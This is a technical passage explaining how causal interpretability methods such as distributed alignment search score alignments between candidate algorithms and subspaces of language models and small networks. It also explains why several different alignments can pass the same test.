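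The finding for BERT is also firmer than the one for the small network, because finding the parts is stronger evidence than failing to find them. A later rerun of the hierarchical equality experiment with non-linear maps reopened the question of what the small network stores, as the section on fitting any algorithm to any network explains.

### Four algorithms for one price question

Both of these networks had been trained on the task under study. Wu and colleagues tested whether DAS would work on Alpaca, a general language model not adapted to the task. They gave Alpaca a price below ten dollars and told it to answer "yes" if the price lay between two given amounts and "no" otherwise. They kept the difference between the two amounts between 2.50 and 7.50 dollars because Alpaca made too many errors outside that range. Within it, Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time.

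The table lists the best IIA for each of their four candidate algorithms, next to the approximate score of a random rotation.

| Variable or variables | Best IIA | Random rotation | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the price above the lower bound? | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.1 |
| Is it above the lower bound? Is it below the upper bound? | 0.86 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| The midpoint between the bounds | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.4 |
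| The pair of bounds | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

The random baseline is higher for the last two because exchanging those variables changes the algorithm's answer less often. The last column gives the gain in IIA over the random rotation as a share of the gain needed to match Alpaca's own accuracy of 0.85. Wu and colleagues scale the colours of their score maps in the same way. The share can exceed 1 because an exchange sometimes puts the model in a better state than it reached by itself.

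Of the two algorithms that passed, the one with two variables contains the other. It has the same lower-bound check, and exchanging that check has the same effect in both, so if Alpaca runs the larger algorithm, it must also match the smaller one. The slightly lower score for two variables is unsurprising, since the search has to fit both at once. In both of the algorithms that did worse, Alpaca would carry forward information about the bounds instead of the result of a comparison. But Wu and colleagues searched only from the first digit of the price onwards, and the bounds come earlier in the prompt, so Alpaca could still store them at their own tokens despite the low scores.

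The boundary checks aligned in layer 10, a token or two after the price, and in later layers at the last token of the prompt. At the layer 10 location, the two-variable algorithm scored 0.83, compared with 0.53 for a random rotation. The score dropped sharply at the four tokens between the two locations. Wu and colleagues infer that the model completes both checks shortly after reading the price and later copies the results to the last token, where it produces its answer. The midpoint and the pair of bounds showed no such pattern and scored somewhat above their baseline almost everywhere. In the successful runs, each variable needed only 5% to 10% of the dimensions.

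Wu and colleagues tested whether an alignment depends on the numbers or wording in its training prompts. They trained one for the lower-bound check on prompts with the bounds 5.49 and 8.49, then used it unchanged with 2.51 and 5.51. IIA was 0.94 on the first pair of bounds and 0.95 on the second, equal to the model's accuracy on each. When they put irrelevant sentences such as "Pigeons love rooftop cinema nights" in front of the prompt, the two-variable algorithm still scored 0.83. It also scored 0.83 when the model had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no". The alignment transferred least well in the last layers at the last token, which suggests that those layers already prepare the particular answer word.

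They also tested the two-variable algorithm on 1,000 inputs that Alpaca gets wrong, and the best IIA was 0.71. Since the model's accuracy on these inputs is zero by design, they take this as a sign that it runs the same mechanism on them and narrowly misses the right answer. But zero is the wrong baseline, because there are only two possible answers. When the model is wrong on the base input, a subspace with no effect agrees with the algorithm whenever the exchange should flip the answer. Stronger evidence is that the scores across layers and tokens had a correlation of 0.84 with those from the main experiment.

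### Separating the attributes of a city

When a language model reads "Paris", it needs to have the city's country, continent and language available, because the rest of the prompt could depend on any of them. Replacing the whole activation vector with the one for Tokyo would change all three. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, asked whether replacing only the part of the vector in a subspace could change one attribute and leave the others alone. They tested methods for finding such subspaces in Llama2-7B, using data on cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations.

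They give each subspace two scores. Suppose that it should hold the continent. If the base is "Paris is in the continent of" and the source is about Tokyo, the answer should become "Asia". The share of such cases that come out right is called Cause. If the base is "People in Paris speak", the answer should remain "French", and the share of these cases that come out right is called Iso, for isolation. The overall score is the average:

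$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{Cause} + \text{Iso}).$$

A subspace with no effect on the answers scores close to 100% on Iso and close to 0% on Cause, or about 50% overall. On entities that were absent from the training data, exchanging the whole vector scored 40.5%, exchanging selected neurons scored 52.2%, and DAS scored 56.5%. Ordinary DAS trains only for Cause, so Huang and colleagues added a second term to the loss that penalises changes to other attributes. This raised the score to 60.1% on these entities, and to 65.6% on known entities in new prompts, using about 4% of the dimensions.

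These are modest gains over 50%, and some attributes were harder to separate than others. Language and continent could be separated, but changing a city's country also changed its language, even with the second loss term, and latitude and longitude were just as hard to separate. All five methods that learn from labelled examples had difficulty with the same hard pairs, which suggests that the difficulty comes from how Llama2 stores the attributes and not from any one search. Results also varied by layer. For the country subspace, Iso rose from about 0.5 in layer 8 to 0.8 in layer 16, where the overall score was highest.

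### Learned subspaces, neurons and dictionaries of features

Unlike DAS, a sparse autoencoder can be trained without a candidate algorithm. It is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. Researchers often hope that each feature stands for one concept. If so, a variable should correspond to a handful of features, and researchers would only need to pick them out.

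*MIB* compares these options on newer models, the largest being Llama-3.1 with eight billion parameters. Besides city attributes, it includes multiple-choice questions and addition. The algorithm for multiple choice first finds the position of the right answer in the list, then retrieves the letter at that position. For addition, the variable is the carry. If the base is 17 + 25 and the carry comes from 30 + 47, where the units don't carry, the answer should be 32 instead of 42.

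The scores below are percentages for Llama-3.1 at the best layer. A learned mask, guided by the algorithm's outputs, selects which neurons or autoencoder features to exchange.

| Variable | Whole vector | Autoencoder features | Neurons | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the answer, simple questions | 68 | 65 | 73 | 91 |
| Position of the answer, school science | 72 | 67 | 82 | 84 |
| Continent of a city | 62 | 72 | 80 | 83 |
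| Language of a city | 57 | 57 | 64 | 70 |
| Country of a city | 53 | 57 | 59 | 64 |
| Carry in two-digit addition | 45 | 55 | 58 | 65 |

DAS has the highest score in every row, and autoencoder features do worse than plain neurons. In the two-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model, features and neurons had closer scores, with features slightly ahead on some variables. Huang and colleagues point out that the autoencoder is at a disadvantage because it reproduces activations imperfectly, so every exchange adds an error. DAS also has an advantage because it can build directions for the variable at hand, while the other methods have to choose from existing ones.

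The table leaves out the letter of the answer. For that variable, DAS scored 100% in Llama-3.1 on the simple questions, but so did exchanging the whole vector. At some late layer, the last token's vector contains the finished answer, so exchanging the whole vector exchanges the answer too. A perfect score for a variable close to the output is therefore easy to get and is weak evidence about the earlier steps. The position of the answer is a better test because the algorithm computes it earlier. Even so, in Qwen-2.5, the smallest of the three models, exchanging the whole vector scored 99% for the position at the best layer, so a learned subspace could improve on it very little.

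The search failed most clearly on the carry. *MIB* describes the results for Gemma-2 as no better than chance and those for Llama-3.1 as faint signs of success. The difference is probably because Llama-3.1 represents a number such as 17 as a single token, while Gemma-2 splits it into digits. The search for a carry in four-digit addition, described in the previous section, did no better. In Gemma-2, DAS again missed something, scoring 35% on the carry while the best set of neurons scored 43%. A set of neurons is a kind of subspace, so a complete search with enough dimensions would have scored at least 43%.

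Two newer methods have changed the scores for city attributes. One is the non-linear DAS from the 2025 competition. Arad and colleagues report that, at the best layer of Llama-3.1, the tanh version raised the score for country from 64% to 79% and for language from 70% to 79%. The version with a small neural network did about equally well, so its extra flexibility added almost nothing on this task.

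The other method learns its dictionary without a candidate algorithm. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) divides the activation space into many overlapping regions, each with a centre and a few directions in which nearby activations tend to vary. It then uses the same kind of mask to select the centres and directions that match a variable. In Llama-3.1, it reports scores of 82% for continent, 67% for language and 63% for country, all within two points of the DAS scores it compares against. But on the multiple-choice task, the method scored 71%, against 92% for DAS.

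Shafran and colleagues repeated the test in Gemma-2 with the centres alone. The scores for city attributes hardly changed, but the multiple-choice score fell from 80% to 39%. The rough location of a city's activation vector therefore seems to be enough to identify its continent, while the position of an answer depends on finer differences within a region. The city results also mean that a linear subspace and a set of regions can match the same variable about equally well, although they are quite different accounts of how the model stores it.

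### How to read a partial score

Apart from the finished answer and the answer's position in Qwen-2.5, the best DAS scores in *MIB* lie between 35% and 93%. For the country of a city, half of the test prompts ask about some other attribute, so a subspace with no effect would score about 50%. The learned subspace scores 64%, gaining 14 of the remaining 50 points. For continent, the gain is about 33 points, or somewhat fewer if the test includes cities that share a continent, because an exchange with no effect is then right more often.

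Wu and colleagues compared Alpaca, which is wrong 15% of the time, with algorithms that never make a mistake, so they would have expected an IIA well below 1 even if they had found the right algorithm and the right subspace. An algorithm that also reproduced the model's errors could in principle score higher. *MIB* discards every input that the model gets wrong, so such errors can't explain why the country score is only 64%.

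A low score may mean that the algorithm is wrong. It may also mean that the model spreads the variable over several tokens or layers, while most searches exchange one vector at a time. The map may be too rigid, or the search may have stopped too early, as it did for the left result in hierarchical equality. We can't tell from the score alone which explanation is right. The rise from 64% to 79% with a non-linear map is similarly hard to interpret. Either Llama-3.1 stores the country in a way that a rotation can't isolate, or the more flexible map supplied part of the answer.

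The same average can also result from opposite failures. A subspace could have a Disentangle score of 70% because it always preserves the other attributes but changes the target only 40% of the time, or because it always changes the target but damages the other attributes in 60% of cases. Anyone who wanted to edit the model would need to know whether the subspace was too weak, as in the first case, or too broad, as in the second. Reporting Cause and Iso separately would show which, as would breaking the score down by type of input.

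Partial scores are most useful for comparing candidates on the same model and task, each against its own baseline. Wu and colleagues had good reason to prefer the boundary checks to the midpoint, because only the boundary checks came close to the ceiling. Raw scores can mislead when compared across tasks. The midpoint reached 0.70 in Alpaca, and Wu and colleagues call it an inaccurate hypothesis. The country of a city had a lower score, 0.64 in Llama-3.1, yet *MIB* counts it as evidence that the attribute has its own subspace, though weaker evidence than in Gemma-2.

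Geiger and colleagues give partial scores a formal meaning, in which an IIA of 0.9 means that the network and the algorithm agree, on average, on 90% of the exchanges in the test. This supports a prediction about new exchanges of the same kind. But a subspace with no effect can also agree with the algorithm on many pairs, so the score does not show that the network runs the algorithm on 90% of its inputs and something else on the rest. Wu and colleagues make a stronger claim only for an IIA of 1, which in their view identifies a correct causal structure in the model, "though perhaps not the only correct abstraction".

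## Why can one algorithm fit several subspaces?

IIA compares outputs, so two subspaces get the same score whenever swapping either one produces the same answers. The two may be the same subspace described in different coordinates, or they may be different locations. A network with three neurons is enough to show how each case arises.

### Half of all directions pass

Suppose a network's input $v$ is −1 or 1, its activations $(h_1, h_2, h_3)$ are $(v, v, 0)$, and its output is the sign of $h_1 + 3h_3$. The third neuron is always 0, so the network correctly outputs the sign of $h_1$. The second neuron holds a copy of $v$ that has no effect on the output. The candidate algorithm stores $v$ in a variable $V$ and outputs the sign of $V$.

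Now take a line in the plane of $h_1$ and $h_2$, at an angle $t$ from the $h_1$ axis. Its direction is $u = (\cos t, \sin t, 0)$. If the base and the source have the same $v$, exchanging the component along this line changes nothing, and the network and the algorithm agree. If the base is −1 and the source is 1, their activations differ by (2, 2, 0), which has the component $2(\cos t + \sin t)$ along $u$. The exchange adds that multiple of $u$ to the base's activations, so

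$$h_1' = -1 + 2(\cos t + \sin t)\cos t = \cos 2t + \sin 2t = \sqrt{2}\,\cos(2t - 45^\circ).$$

The algorithm outputs 1 for this pair, and the network does too if $h_1'$ is positive. This requires $2t - 45^\circ$ to be strictly between −90° and 90°, so $t$ must be strictly between −22.5° and 67.5°. With the base at 1 and the source at −1, all the signs are reversed and the condition is the same. Every line in this range therefore has an IIA of 1. For lines outside it, the network matches the algorithm only when the base and source are equal, so the IIA is 0.5, the same as for a subspace with no effect.

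At 60°, the direction is (0.50, 0.87, 0), which lies mostly along $h_2$. The exchange turns (−1, −1, 0) into (0.37, 1.37, 0), and the output changes to 1 as the algorithm requires. This works because an exchange uses the line twice, once to measure how the two inputs differ and once to change the activations. Since $h_2$ varies with $v$, it adds to the measured difference, and the line's $h_1$ component is just large enough for the exchange to change the output. If $h_2$ were always 0, the lines that pass would run from −45° to 45°. The unused copy in $h_2$ shifts this range towards $h_2$ by 22.5°.

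Lines repeat after a 180° rotation, so half of them pass. This is because exchanging along one line from source to base gives the same activations as exchanging along the perpendicular line from base to source. Both take the component along the first line from the source and the perpendicular component from the base. When the inputs differ, the algorithm requires opposite answers in the two cases, so if one line passes, the perpendicular one must fail.

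The lines that pass are competing hypotheses, because the same edit has different effects depending on the line. Suppose we try to delete the variable by setting the component along the line to zero. At 0° or 45°, this sets $h_1$ to 0, and the network can no longer distinguish the inputs. At 60° it leaves $h_1$ at $0.32v$, so every answer is still right, while at 22.5° it leaves $h_1$ at $-0.21v$, so every answer is wrong.

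### More inputs and finer outputs

So many lines pass partly because the test uses only two inputs. For any base value $v_b$ and source value $v_s$, the exchange gives

$$h_1' = (1 - g)\,v_b + g\,v_s, \qquad g = (\cos t + \sin t)\cos t.$$

When $v$ can only be −1 or 1, any $g$ above one half gives the right sign, including the value at 60°, 0.683. If we also allow the inputs −3 and 3, and take −3 as the base and 1 as the source, $h_1'$ is 0.317 × (−3) + 0.683 = −0.27. The network then outputs −1 where the algorithm gives 1, so the 60° line no longer fits the algorithm.

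| Values of $v$ | What has to match | Lines that pass |
|---|---|---|
| −1, 1 | Answer | −22.5° to 67.5° |
| −3, −1, 1, 3 | Answer | −12.1° to 57.1° |
| −10, −1, 1, 10 | Answer | −4.8° to 7.4°, and 37.6° to 49.8° |
| Any number except 0 | Answer | 0° and 45° |
| −1, 1 | Probabilities | 0° and 45° |

With inputs of −10 and 10, the lines in the middle of the range also fail. Their $g$ is greater than 1, so the exchange subtracts some of the base's value, which changes the sign when the base is large. If $v$ can be any number except 0, only $g = 1$ always works.

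In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) describe the general case, in which the evidence leaves a class of hypotheses that the interventions used so far cannot distinguish. They compare this to two iron filings that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet, because only one is magnetised. For exchanges between −1 and 1, the 90° range of lines is such a class, and each new input value can split it further.

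The other reason is that the output depends on $h_1$ only through its sign. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* calls a subspace "behaviorally binary" if it affects the output only through the signs of its coordinates. The paper argues that exchanges which change the size of such a coordinate but not its sign are harmless to a claim about which directions matter, even if they produce activations that no real input would. That argument assumes the directions are already known. If they still have to be found, the output's insensitivity to size allows a search to settle on a line up to 67.5° away from $h_1$.

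The last row of the table removes the slack by comparing probabilities. Let the network assign the output 1 a probability of $\sigma(h_1 + 3h_3)$, and require the exchange to reproduce the probabilities of the source input. Now $h_1'$ has to equal 1, where before it only had to be positive, and $\cos 2t + \sin 2t = 1$ holds only at 0° and 45°. The line at 0° is the direction in this plane that affects the output, and the line at 45° is the direction in which the activations vary. Both transfer the whole of $v$. They differ in whether $h_2$ changes too, which no output can reveal. (If the line may also tilt towards $h_3$, a continuous family of lines passes even this test. A later section covers such dormant directions.)

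Matching probabilities is harder for other algorithms. An algorithm usually gives one right answer, so the probabilities to match have to come from a real input on which all the algorithm's variables have the desired values. In the toy network, the source is such an input. In the XOR example, replacing the value of "A or B" on base 11 with its value from source 00 makes "A or B" false while "A and B" stays true. No input produces that combination, so there are no natural probabilities to compare with.

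The DAS loss keeps falling as the effect of the exchange grows, so it doesn't require an exact match either. If we restrict the search to this plane, the loss is lowest at 22.5°, where the exchange overshoots to $h_1' = 1.41$. DAS would therefore choose a direction that is neither the one that affects the output nor the one in which the activations vary.

### Changes of coordinates and added directions

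So far we have exchanged single lines, but we can also exchange the whole plane of $h_1$ and $h_2$, again with an IIA of 1. One researcher might describe this plane by the two neurons, and another by its two diagonals. In the first description, both coordinates equal $v$, so the variable seems to be stored twice. In the second, one coordinate is $\sqrt{2}\,v$ and the other is always 0, so the variable seems to be stored once. The exchange replaces the whole plane either way, so the researchers agree on the location. They would disagree only if they gave the individual coordinates a meaning, and the test does not support doing that.

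The plane also contains the $h_1$ axis, which passes by itself. Adding $h_2$ to the subspace makes no difference because changing $h_2$ never changes the output. In the terms of *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, $h_2$ lies in the behavioural null-space. For a function $\psi$ that computes the output from the activations, and a set $X$ of activation vectors, this is

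$$\mathcal{N}(\psi, X) = \{\,n : \psi(x + n) = \psi(x) \text{ for every } x \text{ in } X\,\}.$$

The definition depends on both $\psi$ and $X$. If $\psi$ is the number $h_1 + 3h_3$, adding $(a, b, c)$ has no effect only when $a + 3c = 0$. If $\psi$ is the sign of that number, and $X contains just the two natural activation vectors, adding $(a, b, c)$ has no effect whenever $a + 3c$ lies between −1 and 1. The second set of vectors is much larger and includes short vectors in every direction. It isn't a subspace, because a long enough multiple of most of these vectors changes the output.

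Adding a direction with no effect creates only a minor disagreement about location. Two researchers who report $h_1$ alone and $h_1$ with $h_2$ agree that $h_1$ matters, and they could settle the rest by finding the smallest subspace that passes, but dropping $h_2$ would not raise the score. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, used DAS to study how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" They tried a range of subspace sizes, and the largest usually scored best. They report 8 dimensions for months and weekdays and 16 for hours and ordinary addition, in each case the largest size they tried. Those tasks may need all these dimensions, but the same result would appear if some of the dimensions had no effect.

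A direction can also have little effect on one output and a strong effect on the next. *Beyond the Readout* used DAS to find 22-dimensional subspaces that hold the result of an addition or subtraction in Gemma4-12B, which writes numbers one digit at a time. The paper splits each subspace into nine directions that the output layer uses to tell the ten digits apart and 13 that it cannot detect. When the first digit had to change, exchanging the nine gave the source's digit a probability of 95%, while exchanging the 13 gave it only 14%. Someone who scored only the first digit would therefore have little reason to include the 13, even though they hold information about what comes next. In cases like taking the nine directions from a run with the answer 52 and the 13 from a run with the answer 57, the model wrote the second run's number 69% of the time.

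Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make a similar argument about steering, in which researchers add a fixed vector $s$ to the activations to change a model's behaviour. For small changes, the effect on the output scores is approximately $Js$, where the matrix $J$ contains the sensitivity of each score to each activation. If $Jn = 0$ for some vector $n$, adding any multiple of $n$ to $s$ leaves this effect unchanged. This holds for a single prompt, but $J$ changes from prompt to prompt. A vector that has no effect on one prompt may have an effect on another, so fewer vectors are interchangeable across all prompts than on any single one.

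Their experiments support the claim only weakly. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, they added random vectors of length 1, perpendicular to $s$, while steering for traits such as formality and sentiment. The measured traits changed by about 0.12 and 0.13 standard deviations on average. But a vector of length 1 may be too small, compared with ordinary activations, to have much effect in any direction. They also compared steering vectors from two methods. One averages the differences between contrasting prompts, and the other finds the direction of greatest variation. The two vectors pointed in very different directions, in one case nearly opposite, but their effects differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. This could mean that many directions work equally well, or that neither vector did much at the strength they used.

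Steering also differs from an exchange in what determines the size of the change. In steering, the researcher chooses how far to move along $s$, so adding a component to $s$ that has no effect leaves the result unchanged. In an exchange, the size depends on the activations along the same direction, so tilting a line towards $h_2$ in the toy network changes the effect of an exchange along it, although $h_2$ never affects the output.

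### Copies in other neurons, positions and layers

A probe would find $v$ in $h_2$, but exchanging $h_2$ alone scores 0.5, so an unused copy cannot pass by itself. Suppose instead that the network uses both copies and outputs the sign of $h_1 + h_2 + 3h_3$. With −1 as the base and 1 as the source, exchanging either neuron alone gives 1 − 1 = 0, a tie, so neither passes. Exchanging along a line at angle $t$ makes the sum $2\sin 2t$, which is positive for every angle strictly between 0° and 90°, so every line between the two neurons passes. If the probabilities have to match too, the sum must be 2, which leaves only the diagonal. The two neurons therefore hold the variable together rather than individually.

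Copies of $v$ in successive layers can each pass the test separately. Suppose the original network first stores $h_1 + 3h_3$ in a neuron of the next layer and then takes its sign. Exchanging that neuron also gives an IIA of 1. This is consistent with the result for $h_1$, because $v$ passes through both places on its way to the output. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different subspaces, since each then implies a different causal path from input to output. That is reasonable for competing lines such as those at 0° and 60°. Taken literally, though, it would also count two successive stages of one path as incompatible, even though both can be part of a single explanation.

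Language models have many opportunities for such copies because each layer adds its results to a running vector of activations, where information can stay available until a later layer removes or overwrites it. Geiger and colleagues searched BERT for subspaces matching an algorithm whose only variable is the entailment relation between two words. With the largest subspace they tried, IIA was 0.91 in layer 7 and 1.00 in layers 9 and 11. Despite their equal scores, the subspaces in layers 9 and 11 may hold different information. The researchers found that the layer 9 subspace held the two words separately, but they did not run the same check in layer 11, where BERT could already have computed the relation.

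Feucht and colleagues found a clearer boundary in Llama-3.1-8B. They searched at the last token of the prompt, before and after each of the two blocks in every layer. The number of months to add becomes available at that token in layer 15. IIA for the starting month is close to 100% just before the second block of layer 18, and about 80 percentage points lower just after it. IIA for the answer reaches 100% after layer 18. They conclude that the model combines the two inputs in that layer's second block. Weekdays, hours and ordinary addition gave much the same pattern, although the researchers trained a separate search for each task. Several layers can therefore fit the same variable, but the range of layers that fit can end sharply where the model uses the variable.

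A model can copy a variable from one token to another. In Alpaca, Wu and colleagues found the results of the price comparisons near the price and, in later layers, at the end of the prompt. Once the model has copied a result, editing the earlier location doesn't change the copy. Two researchers who each report a different one of these locations may both be right, but they would need to edit the model at different layers.

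The directions that encode a variable can also change from layer to layer. *Beyond the Readout* tracks the intermediate results of multiplication in Gemma4-12B, such as 7 × 6 = 42 in 47 × 6. A subspace learned for this product in layer 36 gradually becomes less aligned with the multiplication subspaces in later layers. Directions found in two distant layers could therefore seem to conflict when the model has only re-encoded the same quantity.

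### Do repeated searches find the same subspace?

Training DAS again from another starting point would show whether its result depends on chance. Most reports do not include this comparison because researchers tend to keep only the best run, as Geiger and colleagues did.

Agreement between runs would not prove that the subspace is unique. In the plane of the toy network, the DAS loss has a single lowest point at 22.5°, and gradient descent would reach it from almost any starting angle. Repeated runs would therefore agree almost perfectly, even though every other line in the 90° range also has an IIA of 1. Disagreement would be more informative, because it would show that the score does not determine a single subspace in practice.

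Researchers compare two subspaces using principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The next is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on. Two lines have only one principal angle, which is 60° for the lines at 0° and 60°. In spaces with thousands of dimensions, unrelated subspaces are nearly perpendicular. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) calculates an average principal angle of 88.7° between small random subspaces in about 4,000 dimensions.

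*Beyond the Readout* compares independently trained DAS subspaces, measuring their overlap as the average squared cosine of the principal angles, which is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. The subspaces for addition and subtraction have an overlap of 0.45, and those from repeated runs for the same variable overlap more. Two random 22-dimensional subspaces of the model's 3,840 dimensions would have an expected overlap of 0.006. But each search starts inside the smaller space that contains 90% of the variation in the activations, so some of the overlap may come from the starting point. The result suggests that repeated runs recover much of the same subspace, though not necessarily all of it.

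The same experiments show that differences between runs can matter. The researchers trained three subspaces on addition problems written as text, where their effects differed by only about 5%. They then reused each subspace on addition problems shown as images. There, the three had 31%, 25% and 34% of the effect of the same image-trained subspace. The best therefore transferred more than a third better than the worst, a gap that could not have been predicted from their effects on the text problems.

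*Invariant Atoms* (2026) provides related evidence from a method other than DAS. It trains small sets of directions in seven language models, five times for each model. The average cosine of the principal angles between runs is between 0.81 and 0.89, compared with about 0.02 for the random subspaces above. However, each model's five runs start from the same subspace, so they show only how much randomness in training changes the result, not whether a different starting subspace would lead to a different solution.

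Feucht and colleagues also compared subspaces from separate searches, though for different tasks. Subspaces for the same variable overlap most at similar layers. To test whether the tasks share a mechanism, they inserted activations from ordinary sums into questions about months. For example, activations from "6 + 8" should make the model answer "February", because 14 is two more than 12 and February is the second month. The exchange worked about as often as the model answers such questions correctly without intervention. But they exchanged the combined subspace of the two tasks, which would succeed even if each search had found only part of what the model uses.

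## How many alignments turn up when a small network is searched exhaustively?

The network in the previous section was built with an unused copy of its variable, so we would expect several lines to pass. Méloux and colleagues studied how often several alignments pass in networks that learn their weights. They trained networks small enough for a computer to try every group of neurons, and counted the alignments with an IIA of 1.

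### What the search covered

The networks compute logic gates such as AND, OR and XOR. Each network has two inputs, two hidden layers of equal width (two to five neurons) and one output per gate. Training uses inputs of 0 and 1, usually with a little random noise, and stops when the mean squared error falls below 0.001 per gate.

The candidate algorithms are logical formulas. Méloux and colleagues assume that a neuron can compute AND or OR, or pass a value on, so the network's depth limits the number of sequential steps in a formula. They generated every formula within that limit from AND, OR and NOT. With three steps, 56 formulas compute XOR. Formulas that differ only in the order of their parts, such as "A or B" and "B or A", count as one.

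For each formula, the search tries every assignment of the intermediate gates to groups of neurons. It tests each assignment by exchanging one gate at a time for all 16 ordered pairs of inputs. The paper calls a perfect alignment a perfect mapping.

Some perfect alignments differ only by neurons that have no effect, and counting them all would inflate the total, so Méloux and colleagues count only minimal mappings. Their definition refers to mappings with "larger images", which is hard to interpret, but every alignment they print uses a single neuron per gate. The condition evidently keeps the smallest groups of neurons that align perfectly.

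### What the search found

In one network trained on XOR, Méloux and colleagues tested just two formulas and found 159 minimal perfect alignments. Both formulas had alignments among the 159, so neither the algorithm nor its location was unique. When they searched for circuits first, they found 85 in the same network that computed XOR without error. These had an average of 536 interpretations each.

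They then trained many more networks from different random starting weights. As the width grew from two neurons to five, the median number of minimal perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one. The medians exclude networks in which the search found no alignment.

Part of the increase comes from having more groups of neurons to test. A layer of two neurons has three non-empty groups, and a layer of five has 31. If each gate uses neurons from one of the two hidden layers, a formula with two intermediate gates has 36 possible placements at width two and 3,844 at width five. For a formula with four gates, the number rises from 1,296 to about 15 million. The median grew by a factor of about 460, which is between the growth factors for these two cases. The wider networks therefore have many more matches, but a given placement isn't necessarily more likely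 to pass.

The network with 159 alignments is also an extreme example. In a comparison of training with and without noise, Méloux and colleagues found an average of about ten alignments per network:

| Average per network | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas that fit | 2.70 | 2.56 |
| Minimal alignments per formula | 2.84 | 3.05 |
| Minimal alignments in total | 9.86 | 9.89 |

The differences between the two columns could easily be due to chance. But noise cut the number of circuits by almost half and multiplied the number of interpretations of each.

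Longer training reduced the ambiguity slightly. Méloux and colleagues varied the error at which training stopped from 0.1 down to 0.000001. At 0.00001 and below, somewhat fewer formulas fit, but those that did had as many alignments as before. Imperfect learning of the gates therefore doesn't fully explain the ambiguity.

Training one network on several gates at once had a clearer effect. At a width of three, the number of alignments per gate fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, and did not change significantly after that. Méloux and colleagues had expected a decrease, because a network with more to compute should use its neurons more efficiently. They also varied the distribution of the training data. Overall, they think training conditions may reduce the number of explanations but are unlikely to solve the problem.

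Several explanations turned up even in untrained networks whose random weights happened to compute a gate, so the ambiguity can arise without learning. A few spare neurons and a test with 16 possible input pairs can be enough to produce it.

### One network in detail

A full list of matches shows how much the alignments disagree, which the counts alone don't. Méloux and colleagues give such a list for one XOR network with three neurons per layer. Four of the 56 formulas fit, with 12 alignments in total. The table numbers these formulas 1 to 4 and the neurons of the first hidden layer from first to third.

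| | Formula | Location of its gates | Alignments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (A or B) and not (A and B) | "A or B" in the first or third neuron, "not (A and B)" in the second | 2 |
| 2 | not [(A and B) or not (A or B)] | "not (A or B)" in the first or third neuron, "A and B" in the second | 2 |
| 3 | Formula 2, and (A or B) | "A and B" in the second neuron, "A or B" and its negation in the first and third in either order, the result of formula 2 in either of two neurons of the next layer | 4 |
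| 4 | not [(A and B) or not (A or B) or not (A or B)] | The same neurons as formula 3 | 4 |

Formulas 1 and 2 describe the same computation. By De Morgan's law, "neither X nor Y" means the same as "not X and not Y", so formula 2 is formula 1 with its gates negated. A neuron that holds "A or B" also holds "not (A or B)", since the two differ only in which activation we call true. Both formulas use the same neurons and predict the same output for every exchange. Formulas 3 and 4 are related in the same way. The list therefore contains two distinct algorithms and six distinct alignments.

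Méloux and colleagues say they exclude trivial variations, such as negated gates, when they enumerate algorithms, but these pairs appear in the list as separate formulas. The larger counts may include such pairs too. If so, they overstate how many different computations fit a network.

The two locations for "A or B" are a real difference, since someone who edits the first neuron does something different from someone who edits the third. It may seem odd that either neuron can pass alone if both hold the same variable. In the previous section, when a network used two equal copies of a variable, exchanging one of them produced a tie. A small handmade network shows how both can pass. Let

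$$h_1 = h_2 = \min(1, A + B), \qquad h_3 = A + B,$$

and let the network output 1 when $h_1 + h_2 - h_3$ exceeds one half. It computes XOR, because the sum is 0, 1, 1 and 0 for the four inputs.

Suppose $h_1$ holds "A or B". With 00 as the base and 01 as the source, the exchange makes the sum 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, so the output is 1, as formula 1 requires. With 01 as the base and 00 as the source, the sum is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, so the output is 0, also as required. Changing one neuron is enough to turn the output on in the first case and off in the second because $h_3$ is 0 on input 00 and 1 on input 01. This difference does not affect formula 1, because "A and B" is false for both inputs. The other 14 pairs also agree, and by symmetry $h_2$ passes too.

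Neither neuron passes if we exchange both of the formula's variables at once. With 01 as the base and 00 as the source again, we now replace $h_3$ together with $h_1$. The formula receives both variables from 00, so it should output 0. The network still has $h_2 = 1$ from the base, so its sum is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 and it outputs 1. If we instead assign "A or B" to $h_1$ and $h_2$ together, the network passes every joint exchange. The minimality condition still discards this pair, because each neuron alone passes when we exchange one variable at a time.

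The same would happen in any layer of three neurons where both placements pass when tested one at a time. Copying $h_2$ and $h_3$ from the run on 00 into the run on 01 produces the same activations as copying $h_1$ from the run on 01 into the run on 00. The formula requires a 0 in the first case and a 1 in the second, but the network can't output both. Méloux and colleagues define IIA for one variable at a time, so their counts can include such alignments.

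### When two algorithms share a subspace

The same kind of reasoning limits how far two algorithms can disagree when they fit the same place. Suppose that variable $V$ of algorithm $A$ and variable $V'$ of algorithm $A'$ both align perfectly with the subspace $U$. For every tested pair,

$$A_{V \leftarrow s}(b) = N_{U \leftarrow s}(b) = A'_{V' \leftarrow s}(b).$$

The middle term is the network's output after the exchange. It doesn't depend on which algorithm the researcher has in mind, so both algorithms must predict it. If the scores are imperfect, the two predictions can differ only where at least one is wrong. Two algorithms that score 0.95 and 0.97 for the same subspace and the same pairs can therefore disagree on at most 8% of those pairs.

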